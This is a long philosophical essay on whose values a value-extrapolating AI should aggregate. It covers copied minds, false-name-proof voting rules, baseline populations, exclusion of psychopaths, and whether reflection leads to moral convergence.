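The simplest fix is to treat identical minds as one. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai describes an intuition that supports this. Suppose you and everyone you know live in a computer simulation, and 100 identical copies of it are running in different places. The organisation running them is short of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep the last one for ever, or take a bet with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, so a utilitarian who values every copy fully should be indifferent. Wei Dai prefers the first option and guesses that most people would too. He infers that the other copies add little as long as one survives.

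Ordinary caution doesn't fully explain the preference, though some readers attributed it to people's tendency to take a certain benefit over a small chance of a much larger one. People are cautious with money because the first hundred dollars are worth more to them than the last hundred, so being cautious with copies in the same way already assumes that later copies are worth less. One reader gave a case without any gambling, in which eight minds must be deleted from a group of nine identical copies of Bob and one of Alice. He thought most of us would delete eight Bobs before we would risk Alice.

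Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues for the opposite view of conscious experience, that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than sharing one. He calls this view Duplication and the alternative Unification. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so there would seem to be no objection to making the copy. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nobody could ever cause any pain, since the painful experience would exist whatever anyone did. Bostrom thinks we should reject a view with that result.

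He also argues that Unification would undermine science. In an infinite universe, some observers measure the temperature of the background radiation wrongly. We trust our own reading of 2.7 kelvin because correct readings are far more common than mistaken ones. Under Unification, each exact experience occurs only once, however many brains have it, so correct readings would no longer be more common.

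Bostrom's argument is persuasive about pain, but it doesn't settle how many votes the copies should get. He explicitly leaves open whether two identical brains belong to one person or two. A designer can agree with him that 31 identical minds in pain have 31 pains and still give them one vote. In practice, though, a rule that merges only perfect duplicates will hardly ever apply, because any two copies stop being identical after running for a few seconds in different rooms. Dr Evil anticipated the rule and gave each copy a different experience to get around it.

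### Weighing minds by computation or experience

Another proposal is to weight each mind by how much computing it will do in future. The files in Dr Evil's archive aren't running, so they would count for nothing unless the AI decided to run them later. An AI that served Dr Evil would presumably switch them all on, and an AI that served everyone else would leave them in storage, so the weights depend on the decision they are supposed to determine.

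Weighting by computation also lets people buy influence by running faster. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could run thousands or even millions of times faster than a human brain, given enough hardware. If one holder of B runs at 31 times the normal speed, she has the weight of 31 people. B then has 70 against 60 for A, the same result she got by copying herself. The reader who made the proposal admitted that it still favours people who can afford more computing power, though he thought the advantage was smaller.

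It isn't even clear how to measure the amount of experience. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, creating two thinner computers that run the same program side by side. On his account there are then two streams of experience, because each half could carry on independently if it received different input. If the insulation leaks, the number of experiences may be a fraction. If a designer gave votes in proportion to experience, the owner of such a computer could double her vote by inserting the insulation.

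Weighting people by hours of *distinct* experience works better. Suppose the copied woman is forty, and she and her 30 copies then live apart for one day. Together they have forty years of shared life plus 31 separate days, so they count for hardly more than one person of forty. After another forty years they have 40 + 31 × 40 = 1,280 distinct years, against 80 for a neighbour of the same age, so they count as 16 people. That seems reasonable, since they have had very different lives. But the rule also gives an eighty-year-old who has never copied herself four times the weight of a twenty-year-old, which few people would accept in an election. The copied woman can also still increase her weight by running faster, because she then accumulates more hours of experience.

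A more technical suggestion is to weight each mind by the length of the description a computer would need to find it. Picking one file out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. If each extra bit halves a mind's weight, as in the standard mathematics of algorithmic probability, Dr Evil's whole archive counts for about as much as one mind outside it. But this method also gives simpler minds more weight. Another reader pointed out that a person could then gain influence by turning herself into a simpler creature with similar wishes, and might damage her mind in the attempt.

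### Counting the people who might have existed

Dr Evil gains by filling the world with actual minds like his. One reader suggested that the AI should consult every human who *could* exist, so that nobody gains by making some of them real. A related suggestion was that barely distinct copies are closer to potential people than to actual ones. Ordinary humans have potential copies too, far more than a trillion, so Dr Evil would still lose.

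Wei Dai replied that this needs a definition of "human" that picks out all human minds from all possible minds, and he didn't see how to write one. If the designers choose a typical human and count every mind close to it, their choice decides the result. If they average the humans who exist, Dr Evil can shift the average by copying himself. There may also be no majority among possible people, since for each one who holds A, there is presumably another much like her who holds B, unless some rule gives certain possible people more weight than others.

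### Discounting similar minds

A more promising repair gives a mind less weight the more it resembles others. One version scores the similarity of each pair of agents from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), then gives each agent a weight of 1 divided by the sum of her similarities to all agents, including herself. If the woman and her 30 identical copies have nothing in common with anyone else, each one's similarities add up to 31. Each therefore gets a weight of 1/31, and together they have one vote. A group of near-copies that are 99% similar to one another would together have only slightly more than one vote.

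But suppose the sixty holders of A grew up in the same culture and are 0.5 similar to one another, while the other holders of B resemble nobody. Each holder of A then has a total similarity of 1 + 59 × 0.5 = 30.5, so the sixty together have 60/30.5, or about 2 votes. The holders of B have 40. The rule cancels the effect of the copying, but it also leaves sixty separate people with about 2 votes. At the same similarity, even a million holders of A would have slightly less than 2 votes. The sixty lose their majority at any similarity above about 0.0085.

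One reader of the story warned that a rule of this kind would give great weight to insane people and little to homogeneous cultures, so that Judaism, Christianity and Islam might each count as one person. Another reader compared the rule to an election in which each party gets one vote, whatever its size.

Statisticians use the same formula to work out how many independent observations a set of correlated observations is worth. Discounting sixty people who all learned their views from the same teacher is right if votes are evidence about some fact. But if votes are how people get a say in what happens to them, the discount penalises them for agreeing. Those sixty people may agree because they discussed their views and found each other's arguments convincing.

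The rule can also miss the copies if it compares whole minds, because Dr Evil can give each copy different random memories until they no longer seem similar. Comparing only values would catch the copies, but it would also count any two people who agree about everything as one person. Similarity can't distinguish a copy from a convert, because they differ in how they came to hold the view.

### Voting rules that ignore duplicates

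A designer might look for a voting rule under which extra copies make no difference, instead of trying to detect the copies. Economists and computer scientists have studied this for elections on the internet, where one person can open several accounts. They call a rule false-name-proof if no voter gains by casting more than one vote. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that majority rule isn't false-name-proof.

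*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies the voting rules, including those that use chance, under which no voter can gain by casting extra votes. It also requires that the rule treat all options alike and that no voter gain by not voting. The only rules that meet these conditions take the following form. With some fixed probability, which may be zero, the rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins. If any voter disagrees, a coin toss decides between the two.

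Suppose there are only two options, A and B, and a supporter of B casts an extra vote for B. Since the rule is false-name-proof, the extra vote can't raise B's chance of winning. It can't lower B's chance either, because then an honest supporter of B who arrived with that vote would do better to stay at home. So the extra vote changes nothing, and by the same reasoning we can remove duplicates one at a time until one vote for A and one for B are left. A rule that treats all voters alike and both options alike can then only toss a coin. The sixty-forty split therefore gets a coin toss, and so would a hundred voters against one.

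The problem gets worse with more options. If there are ten options and everybody has the same favourite, it wins only when it is one of the two that the rule draws, which happens at most one time in five.

In Conitzer's definition, a cheat may cast extra votes that differ from her first. Copies of a single-minded person would all vote the same way, so a weaker condition might be enough, one that assumes a voter can only repeat her own ballot. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, show that a duplicate ballot still can't change the result under this condition. They also show that if voters may rank the options in any order, no deterministic rule can satisfy the condition, reward participation and treat all options alike.

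They describe an exception. Suppose that voters are choosing a set of items, such as a list of things an AI must never do, and that each voter wants an item added to any list exactly when she would want it by itself. Then there are workable rules that copying doesn't affect. These rules require each item to have the support of either at least one voter or all of them. Where one supporter is enough, a single dissenter can get a protection onto the list, and a thousand copies of her can do no more. But a single Dr Evil can add his favourite item in the same way, and he can block any item that needs everyone's support.

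### When extra votes cost something

Wagman and Conitzer recover most of majority rule by assuming that each extra vote has a cost. Suppose a voter gains 1 if her favourite wins and 0 otherwise, and each extra vote costs c. If both sides have some support, the best rule makes the leading option win with probability ½ + c × (its lead), up to 1. Each extra vote then raises an option's chance of winning by at most c, so the expected gain never exceeds the cost. If c is 0.15, an option that leads by 3 votes to 2 wins 65% of the time, and one that leads by four or more always wins. As the electorate grows, close results become rare, and the rule almost always picks the option that the majority prefers.

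This depends on each cheat bearing the full cost of their own extra votes. If supporters of an option can share that cost, the rule has to respond much less to the vote count. With c still at 0.15 and A leading 60 to 40, A would be certain to win under the first rule but would have only about a 56% chance under the group-resistant rule. Wagman and Conitzer calculate that with c at 0.1, the group-resistant rule picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time in a large electorate where each side has between a third and two-thirds of the voters.

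Even the first rule would be no use against Dr Evil, because it depends on the resources a copy takes compared with what he gains by winning. He wants control of the future, and each additional copy takes almost no storage after compression, so c is practically zero and the rule goes back to tossing a coin.

Dr Evil's copies also raise a problem that false accounts don't. When one person opens ten email accounts, she should clearly get one vote, and the only difficulty is finding out who she is. A perfect inspection of Dr Evil's archive would find a trillion minds, and the inspectors would still have to decide how many votes those minds should have.

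### Sharing a vote by descent

A designer can count copies differently from converts because they have different origins. If humans could make any number of exact duplicates of themselves, Shulman and Bostrom expect that constitutions would change to stop elections from being decided by who could afford the most "voting-clones". For example, they suggest that the creator might have to share her voting power with her copies. The woman and her 30 copies would then have 1/31 of a vote each. A would lead by 60 to 40, as it did before she copied herself, and sixty people who agree would still have sixty votes. The theorem about duplicates doesn't apply to this rule, because the rule uses information that isn't on the ballot.

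Sharing one vote among the copies also removes the political reason to make them. It is the best of the repairs if the copies are recent, but it becomes less fair as they age. Suppose the 31 minds live apart for forty years and ten of them come to prefer A. They may now differ from one another as much as sisters do, but the ten can still add only 10/31 of a vote to A. If one of them copies herself 30 times, each of the resulting minds has 1/961 of a vote, though none of them chose to come into existence on these terms.

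Shulman and Bostrom would test the rule by asking whether we'd accept it for humans who could copy themselves. We probably would. The rule treats the original and her copies alike, and it would apply to biological duplicates as well as digital ones. But a copy has 1/31 of the vote of a neighbour with the same abilities who has never copied herself, only because of how the copy came into existence. This is compatible with the principle against discriminating by origin only if equal moral status doesn't require equal votes.

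A designer would also need a rule for minds that aren't copies of anyone. Dr Evil could have software generate a trillion new people who happen to agree with him, and they would have no ancestor with a vote to share. The problem then becomes how to control reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom compare creating such people to using a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They think any society with such machines would soon limit their use, because its welfare system would otherwise go bankrupt. It might hand out permits under a quota, or require parents to deposit enough money to support the child.

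Limits on copying need a way to handle people who break them. In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion about democracy among uploads, a commenter argues that a state that licenses copying would either refuse rights to unlicensed copies, leaving an enormous majority without a vote, or have to grant every copy full rights and use brutal force to stop people from making unlicensed ones. Shared votes partly avoid this dilemma, since an unlicensed copy could have a share without adding to the total. But this would require a reliable record of who came from whom, and Dr Evil would have a strong incentive to falsify it.

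Shulman and Bostrom write that current democratic principles, applied as they stand, would give a huge majority of digital minds control over the government, including taxes and property. Reserving power for humans is one way to avoid this, but they warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing many human groups. In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) again hold that it won't always be appropriate to apply today's human norms to minds so different from ours.

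Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect humans and to keep the institutions that do so. Humans would then be safe under majority rule. But the paper asks whether it is acceptable to engineer the preferences of new minds so precisely, and compares this to editing children's genes to make them respect existing institutions. Another problem arises if the majority is supposed to define human values. Like Dr Evil, though for a much better purpose, the founders would have decided what most minds want before anyone counted.

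## Who belongs to the baseline population

Dr Evil's copies gain influence because the AI counts everyone alive when it starts. Designers might prevent this by first defining "human" and counting only minds that fit the definition. Wei Dai objected that if the definition is based on a prototype mind, whoever chooses the prototype determines the result, and if it is based on an average of existing minds, copies can shift the average. He saw a similar problem with counting only the people alive in 2000, or in 1900, because that locks in the influence that some groups had gained by multiplying before then.

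The prototype gives designers the most power when they use it to generate a population of possible minds. Suppose the hundred agents are on a line, with the sixty holders of A at 0 and the forty holders of B at 10, and the population is every possible mind within 4 units of the prototype. A prototype at 2 then produces a "humanity" that leans towards A, while one at 8 produces a "humanity" that leans towards B. Wei Dai concluded that designers who are free to pick the prototype might as well have the AI extrapolate their own wishes. Designers can also use a prototype to filter existing minds. With a radius of 20, a prototype anywhere between 0 and 10 includes all hundred agents and excludes a chimpanzee at 60. Such a filter is fairly easy to set because the creatures between humans and chimpanzees are extinct. However, it doesn't limit how many copies count, because Dr Evil's copies are as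 close to the prototype as he is.

Copying people can easily shift an average. Suppose the sixty want to keep none of the world's old forest and the forty want to keep all of it, so the average answer is 40%. Adding thirty copies of one of the forty raises it to 54%. The median is less sensitive to small numbers of copies. It stays at 0% with up to nineteen, but jumps to 100% with twenty-one. Either figure would be safe from copying if the designers calculated it from a list of people fixed at a past date, before anyone made copies.

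Any past date chosen for the baseline favors some populations over others. By United Nations estimates, Europe's share of the world's population fell from about 25% in 1900 to about 12% in 2000 and about 9% today, while Africa's rose from about 8% to about 13% and then about 19%. Counting only living people has a similar problem. Baum points out that Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations than other populations do, and that there would be many more Indigenous people without genocide, so a count of the living gives those values less weight than they would otherwise have had. He calls this a principle of "might makes right". He admits that imported diseases might have killed a great many people in the Americas even if the Europeans had meant no harm, so nobody can work out what the population should have been. Using the population of 1491 wouldn't help,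 because nobody can scan the brains of people who died five centuries ago. Even a baseline of 2000 would leave out about two-fifths of the people now alive.

Every date inherits past injustice, but a past date is less open to abuse than a prototype or a running average, because nobody can now change who was alive in 2000. Dr Evil's population increase may be no less legitimate than those of earlier centuries, but designers can still guard against the effect of the next trillion people.

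### The normal human

A prototype would be less arbitrary if biology supplied it. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Christopher Boorse (1977) tried to define normal function without value judgements. His reference class is an age group of one sex of a species, such as women in their twenties. A part's normal function is its statistically typical contribution to survival and reproduction within that class. A disease is an internal state that reduces some function below its typical efficiency. By this definition, a 25-year-old woman whose ovaries release no eggs has a disease, but a 70-year-old woman in the same condition does not.

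On Boorse's account, a trait can be rare without being a defect. Red hair is unusual, but it doesn't stop any part of the body from working. Designers could try the same approach with minds by counting only those whose parts function normally. The forty holders of B would then still count unless some part of their minds had failed.

"Function" here means a contribution to survival and reproduction. A disposition that led people to give up having children for a religious vocation could therefore count as a malfunction, and it's hard to see why that should deprive a monk of his say in what an AI does.

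The philosopher Elselijn Kingma (2007) objects in *What Is It to Be Healthy?* that the choice of reference class is itself a value judgement. Boorse compares people with others of their age and sex. If he compared people with Down's syndrome only with one another, their functioning would be typical and they would count as healthy. Similarly, a gay man might count as dysfunctional among all men but normal among gay men. Boorse can answer that physiologists do generalise by age and sex, and that these classes help explain how bodies work. The choice of class also matters when handing out influence over the future, since a psychopath compared only with other psychopaths is normal. Boorse's answer may justify using his classes in physiology, but it doesn't justify using them for this purpose.

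David Hull (1986), a philosopher of biology, doubted that there is a human nature. In *On Human Nature* he treats a species as a lineage, held together by descent as a family is. Members of a lineage vary, and natural selection depends on that variation. Any trait that all humans now share could disappear in later generations, and those generations would still belong to the lineage, so a trait can be universal for a time without being essential. The traits that people propose as distinctively human, such as language, are also missing in some people whom everyone counts as human. Hull also asked why people should have to be essentially the same to have the same rights.

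Descent is a good test of membership because it includes everyone born to human parents, including infants, monks and psychopaths, and the designers don't have to describe a typical mind. But the test can only identify who holds human values. It doesn't show what those values are. It also admits copies, since they descend from their originals.

### Values from evolution

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on LessWrong, derives the values themselves from human ancestry. Evolutionary psychology explains behaviour by the advantages it gave an animal's ancestors. The post defines human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. These include a liking for flowers, parks and honesty, and a sense of fairness that helps people live in groups. An AI would start with this definition and do the research needed to fill it in. The author expects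 this to be a huge project because he thinks much of the field still consists of plausible but untested stories.

On this definition, human values rank only some outcomes. Killing everybody ranks near the bottom, but evolution may not settle how to trade individual freedom against social cohesion. The author writes in the comments that his definition gives no answer where people disagree. It therefore doesn't make A a human value just because sixty of the hundred hold it, and it doesn't exclude the other forty. The AI still has to do something about A and B, and the definition leaves that decision to the AI's designers.

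The definition is harder to apply to people whose adaptations are unusual. The author considers the possibility that 96–98% of people share the genetic basis of these values while 2–4% carry different gene variants, and says he hasn't specified what should happen then. He seems to have two choices. He could count only what everyone shares, which would exclude any value the 2–4% lack. Or he could count what nearly everyone shares, which would make this a majority definition with a threshold of about 96%, applied to genes. A commenter points out that shared ancestry produces several blood types and could produce several ethical types as well. In *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995), the psychologist Linda Mealey made a related suggestion about psychopathy, that some people inherit a disposition to cheat which is advantageous as long as cheats are rare. If she is right, ruthlessness in a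 few people is an evolved adaptation, just as fairness is in the rest.

According to the post, the AI should serve the interests of every member of the society equally, which today means all humans and, to some extent, their dogs and cats. Another commenter objects that people evolved to favour their own tribe, and that concern for all of humanity came late. The author replies that with eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. That is sensible advice, but it rests on what would happen to us otherwise, since our evolved adaptations alone don't lead to it.

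### Whether to leave out psychopaths

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by a lack of empathy and remorse and a readiness to manipulate others. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined studies of more than 11,000 adults and estimated that 4.5% are psychopaths. In the studies that used the standard clinical checklist, the figure was 1.2%. If both rates held for eight billion people, the size of a baseline population that excluded psychopaths would vary by more than 260 million depending on the test used.

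The usual argument for leaving psychopaths out is that they make no moral judgements for an AI to extrapolate. The evidence for this is weaker than people often assume. In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) asked 109 prisoners to separate acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that only break a convention. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance. Someone can sort acts correctly without caring about any of them, but CEV extrapolates what people want, and psychopaths want things too. They would find a world that ignored all their wishes as unbearable as other people would find a world run on psychopaths' wishes.

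Excluding psychopaths is also circular. The designers need a moral standard to decide who is moral enough to have standing, but they were hoping to get that standard from the people with standing. If they use a test of morality to decide which minds count, it's unclear why a mind must also be human, since a dolphin that passed would seem to have a better claim than a man who failed. If being human matters separately, psychopaths meet that requirement. Some people try to avoid the problem by saying that psychopaths aren't fully human, but this just makes the moral test an unstated part of the definition of "human".

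Arbital describes a way to exclude people by the standard they would apply to others. It addresses the worry that 90% of humanity might, even after extrapolation, be content with a world in which they had rights and could hurt artificial people. The AI first works out the CEV of everyone. It then works out the CEV of those who contributed to the project, weighted by contribution, and uses it to accept or reject the first result. If the first result is rejected, the AI starts again, leaving out any decision process that would neither consult others nor care about their welfare if given unchecked power. It checks the new result against the contributors' CEV in the same way, and shuts down if that result is also rejected.

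People who think the powerful may ignore everyone else have little reason to complain if the powerful ignore them. Excluding them on this basis answers the charge of circularity better than a general test of moral character does, because it applies a person's own principle to them. It would also remove only the part of a mind that thinks this way. But the designers have still decided that indifference to others is disqualifying, while cruelty combined with some concern for others might not be. The contributors also get a veto that nobody else has, which makes them a second, much smaller baseline population.

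How much the exclusion matters depends on the aggregation rule. Under majority rule, if five of the hundred are psychopaths and all five hold A, leaving them out changes 60–40 to 55–40, and A still wins. If the population were split 51–49, removing four holders of A would make B win. Designers have the most reason to exclude psychopaths if the AI acts only on unanimous wishes, because a single psychopath could then block everything unless reflection changed him. A designer who settles for 95% agreement has much less need to decide who is a psychopath, but that threshold also lets the AI override any other 5% minority.

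### A selected few

Designers who may exclude some people could also choose to include only a select few. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, another LessWrong post, proposes starting with a small group such as Nobel Prize winners, perhaps excluding Peace Prize winners. The author argues that a single person might be a psychopath, but that a group reduces this risk. He objects to starting with all of humanity because scanning seven billion brains could be too expensive even after scanning one became possible, and because many people would refuse. If the AI then found no agreement and shut itself down, the world might have gone through a political upheaval for nothing. Laureates resemble one another more than people in general do, so the AI could more easily find wishes they share. He also trusts them more to turn out kind, and worries that humanity as a whole might choose a future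 of mindless pleasure.

One of the first replies was that laureates differ from other people mainly in intelligence, which extrapolation is supposed to supply anyway. Scientific achievement isn't known to go with moral character, so someone looking for that would start elsewhere. Another commenter guessed that people who had to name a moral spokesman for humanity would choose the Pope or the Dalai Lama. The AI would find agreement more easily among similar people because its designers had excluded those who disagree.

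Drawing people at random is a simpler answer to the practical objection. A sample of 10,000 would nearly always reproduce a 60–40 split to within about one percentage point, and the designers wouldn't have to judge anybody. But a random sample can miss small groups. A people of 80,000 has about a 90% chance of having no member in it.

Yudkowsky had already objected that programmers who define wisdom and kindness for themselves are "taking over the world by proxy", and that nobody would want programmers from al-Qaeda to do it. The post's author agrees that he wouldn't want that, but he is happy to rely on his own judgement that al-Qaeda's nominees are worse than humanity and Nobel laureates are better. He considers disenfranchisement trivial compared with the joy and suffering at stake. He may be right about the laureates. But programmers from al-Qaeda would be just as happy to rely on their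 own judgement, and people who share neither judgement have no reason to let either project go ahead.

### Everyone now alive

Yudkowsky's case for counting all existing humans starts from the need for rivals to agree. He treats that group as a Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which is an option people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. In Arbital's example, Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated volition and not Bob's. She can't persuade Carol and Dennis to support this unless they think her volition is closer to theirs than Bob's is, and at that point they might as well include everyone. The people now alive are also the ones who can protest, withdraw support or start a fight over the AI.

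The Arbital entry leaves out the dead because they can't complain about being excluded. It would be reasonable to include the physicist Leo Szilard, for example, but the AI can consider his wishes later if most extrapolated people want it to. Small children and tribes that have never heard of AI can't complain either, but the entry includes them because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, they will be present in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

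A commenter on the entry doubts that equal weight for everyone would keep the peace. If the aim is to stop people from fighting over the AI, each person should get enough influence that they gain nothing by defecting. One vote each would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, and they are the people best able to wreck the agreement. Defenders of equal weight can reply that a complicated bargain is harder to reach and to check. Once one faction adds animals to the count, others will want to add their ancestors, trees, or God with infinite weight. If the factions can't agree, the powerful will decide alone. I think that reply has force, but it supports equal weight for living humans only as long as people find that boundary more obvious than the others.

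Arbital leaves animals out of the baseline population for three reasons. First, humans might be wrong to think that animals matter, and including them would make that mistake permanent, whereas extrapolated humans could add them later if that is right. Second, extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as to rule over other animals as god-emperors. Third, animals aren't party to the agreement. The entry concedes that the first two reasons would equally justify leaving out every human who didn't work on the project, so the case for excluding animals depends on the third. But two of the entry's reasons for including small children, their powerlessness and their presence in the future, also apply to cows.

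The main objection to leaving anyone out is that they then count only as far as those included care about them. Few people would accept a CEV of men alone on the assurance that men, after enough reflection, would want to treat women fairly. Men might well want that, but women would bear the risk that they wouldn't. Humans have a worse record with animals, which they already raise and kill in factory farms for slightly more pleasure from eating.

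Arbital expects a minority to protect animals. Hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a few strong objectors should be enough to prevent it. This works only if the aggregation rule responds to strength of feeling. Under the majority definition, fifty-one people can outvote the ten animal-lovers among the hundred. Even under a more sensitive rule, the ten must use some of their influence to protect animals, while others can use all of theirs for themselves. Arbital defends this as fair because the programmers have no reason to side with the ten in advance. It also argues that if extrapolated humans decide against animals, including them wasn't right in the first place. That argument will reassure only people who already accept that what is right is whatever extrapolated humans want.

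### People and minds that do not exist yet

Future people raise a different problem, because the AI's actions determine who they will be. An AI that tries to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts could create an enormous number of digital minds with one simple wish each, grant those wishes and ignore everybody else. A safer rule is for the AI to serve whoever exists at each moment and add new beings to the baseline as they appear. Under this rule, if humans made simulations full of suffering creatures, the creatures' wish for the suffering to stop would count as soon as they existed.

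Supporters of this rolling baseline expect present members to foresee the effect of new members and to avoid creating minds that would take over. But foresight also helps a majority that wants to entrench itself. If the sixty holders of A control what the AI does, they can have it create a thousand more holders of A, and the forty will never win again. A closed list prevents this, but the suffering creatures then depend on the goodwill of those on the list.

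*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* uses evolution to decide which digital minds count. An uploaded human should count because its motives evolved, although the author calls the counting of copies a thorny problem. The paper argues that an AI built to care only about human welfare would decline moral weight. If given some anyway, it would ask its makers to replace its interests with a scaled copy of everyone else's, which would leave the outcome unchanged. A reader replied that a being's suffering matters whatever its origin. The reader and the author may be addressing different questions, since designers can try to prevent an AI from suffering without giving it a vote. The author's argument about AIs covers only those that turn out as their makers intended.

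### Manipulating the population

Someone could change the result by moving any of these boundaries. Baum defines manipulation as any action that alters a society's aggregate values so that the outcome suits whoever takes it. He sorts manipulations by whether they affect standing, measurement or aggregation, and by whether they happen when designers write the rules or when the AI applies them.

| | While designers write the rules | While the AI applies them |
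|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None listed |

To show how a country could gain from killing, Baum imagines that one country invests in AI and another in weapons. The first builds an AI that serves all living humans. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI adopts the values of the survivors. The attackers might miscalculate and cause a nuclear winter that harms them too. Slower ways to change the population include policies to raise one group's birth rate, forced sterilisation of another group and, if AIs have standing, the mass production of AIs.

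If the list of people closed at a past date, nobody can change it by having children, creating AIs or killing opponents, provided that the AI goes on counting people after they die. The date must already have passed when the designers announce it. Announcing that the list will close next year would give everyone a year to add allies and kill opponents.

The list must also record what people value, or at least enough to work it out later. Otherwise the AI would still count the victims of the attack but have no way to learn what they wanted. Recording values at the same date would also block forced assimilation, since changing people's minds afterwards would not change the record. But it would also block changes that most people would welcome. Baum, for example, considers teaching ethics a good form of manipulation. A record from 1800 would have preserved a good deal of support for slavery.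 CEV relies on extrapolation to make the improvements that teaching and argument would have made.

Closing the list does not stop designers from manipulating the outcome while they write the rules. They can still choose a date or membership rule that favours their allies, word the questions to get the answers they want, or draw districts that waste their opponents' votes. Baum adds that outsiders can hack the system or deceive its designers, and a permanent list would be an attractive target for forgery.

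Baum considers three standards for judging which manipulations are bad: whether the society's existing social choice process opposes them, whether they make the specification of standing, measurement or aggregation worse, and whether an ethical theory independent of social choice condemns them. If only living adults have standing, killing people doesn't violate the second standard, because the dead no longer have any values to leave out. In a dictatorship whose laws don't come from a social choice process, it doesn't violate the first standard either. The only remaining objection to the killings then comes from the third standard, which doesn't depend on counting anyone's values.

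## Whether reflection would remove the disagreement

Copying oneself, killing opponents and picking a convenient baseline date all change how many people hold each view. The convergence thesis says that everybody would come to hold the same view after enough reflection. If it is true, none of these tricks would work. Dr Evil's trillion copies, for example, would end up wanting the same things as the other 8 billion people. An AI that extrapolates the hundred agents would find that all of them agree, although a survey finds them split 60 to 40. How the designers combine people's values would then hardly matter, because there would be only one set to combine.

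People who reflect may converge on the minority's view. Suppose the sixty want to clear an old forest because they expect the land to feed their children, but the soil is too poor to farm. Once they know this, they join the forty who want to leave the forest alone. An AI that followed the majority's initial opinion would have cleared the forest without providing the food they wanted.

The claim that reflection would produce agreement has three versions. The strongest says that all rational agents would converge, including AIs, aliens and any animal that extrapolation could make rational. Designers could then give standing to anything that thinks without changing the result. A more modest version says that all humans would converge. It would then not matter which humans the AI counts, but it could still matter whether the AI also counts cows. The weakest version says only that most humans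 would converge on most questions. If reflection turns a 60–40 split among 100 people into 95–5, the five can still lose every vote, and if copies count as voters, one of the five can still give her side a majority by making 91 copies of herself.

### Why people might converge

The philosopher Michael Smith defends the strongest version in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his analysis, saying that someone has a reason to do something means that she would want herself to do it if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes giving up desires that don't fit with the rest. Smith also thinks that people who argue about reasons are arguing about the same thing. If one person says there is a reason to keep a certain promise and another says there isn't, they contradict each other, which they wouldn't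 if each meant only "a reason for someone with my desires". Smith concludes that reasons exist only if all fully rational agents would want the same things in the same circumstances.

This doesn't show that rational agents would agree. If they wouldn't, Smith's analysis implies that nobody has any reasons of this kind. So he also appeals to history, in which moral argument has produced wide agreement on questions such as slavery. He thinks many remaining disputes persist because one side defers to religious authority instead of thinking the matter through. This is some evidence for convergence, but laws, wars and neighbours also changed people's minds about slavery. And because everyone involved was human, the evidence supports convergence among humans better than among all rational agents.

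In a 2008 essay, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky argued from biology that nearly all humans share the same complicated mental machinery. An organ as complicated as the eye needs many genes that work together. If it needed ten genes, and each occurred independently in a tenth of the population, only one person in ten billion would have a working eye. Natural selection can therefore build complicated organs only out of genes that nearly everyone has, and the same should be true of complicated mental machinery. People can still differ in degree, though. Two people may both be capable of anger and pity, but one may be angrier, just as one may be taller. Many disputes about punishment are about how much weight to give each feeling.

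Shared psychology doesn't guarantee shared aims. Two perfect egoists with the same kind of mind have conflicting aims if each wants the only house on the hill.

Convergence is most convincing in cases like the forest, where the disagreement rests on a factual mistake. It is hard to say how many disagreements are like this. Two people who agree exactly about how much a cow suffers can still disagree about whether the cow's suffering matters more than cheap food.

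### Consistent agents with alien values

Sharon Street argues against the strongest version in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The title refers to the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain as other people do, except for pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday, though he knows that he will hate the agony when it comes. Parfit thought this was plainly irrational. Street replies that someone who really had this pattern of concern, knew all the facts and had no conflicting desires would seem strange but wouldn't be making any mistake.

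She says the same of Allan Gibbard's perfectly consistent Caligula, who wants only to make other people suffer. More knowledge would make him better at it. Smith's defenders could reply that correct deliberation requires more than knowledge and consistency. But if it also requires treating other people's pain as a reason to stop, they have made agreement part of the definition of "rational".

Street's examples undermine a claim about all rational agents by showing that such agents are possible, but they don't show that any human would become one after reflection.

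### Small differences under heavy optimisation

Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, questions whether humans would agree even after reflection. He draws on Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile. An AI that had learned everything about human values except our dislike of boredom might fill the universe with one excellent experience, repeated for ever. Yudkowsky thinks this would be worth almost nothing. But some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition, or with life in a machine that simulates good experiences. If they still felt that way after reflection, their ideal future would be about as bad by Yudkowsky's standards as a universe full of paperclips.

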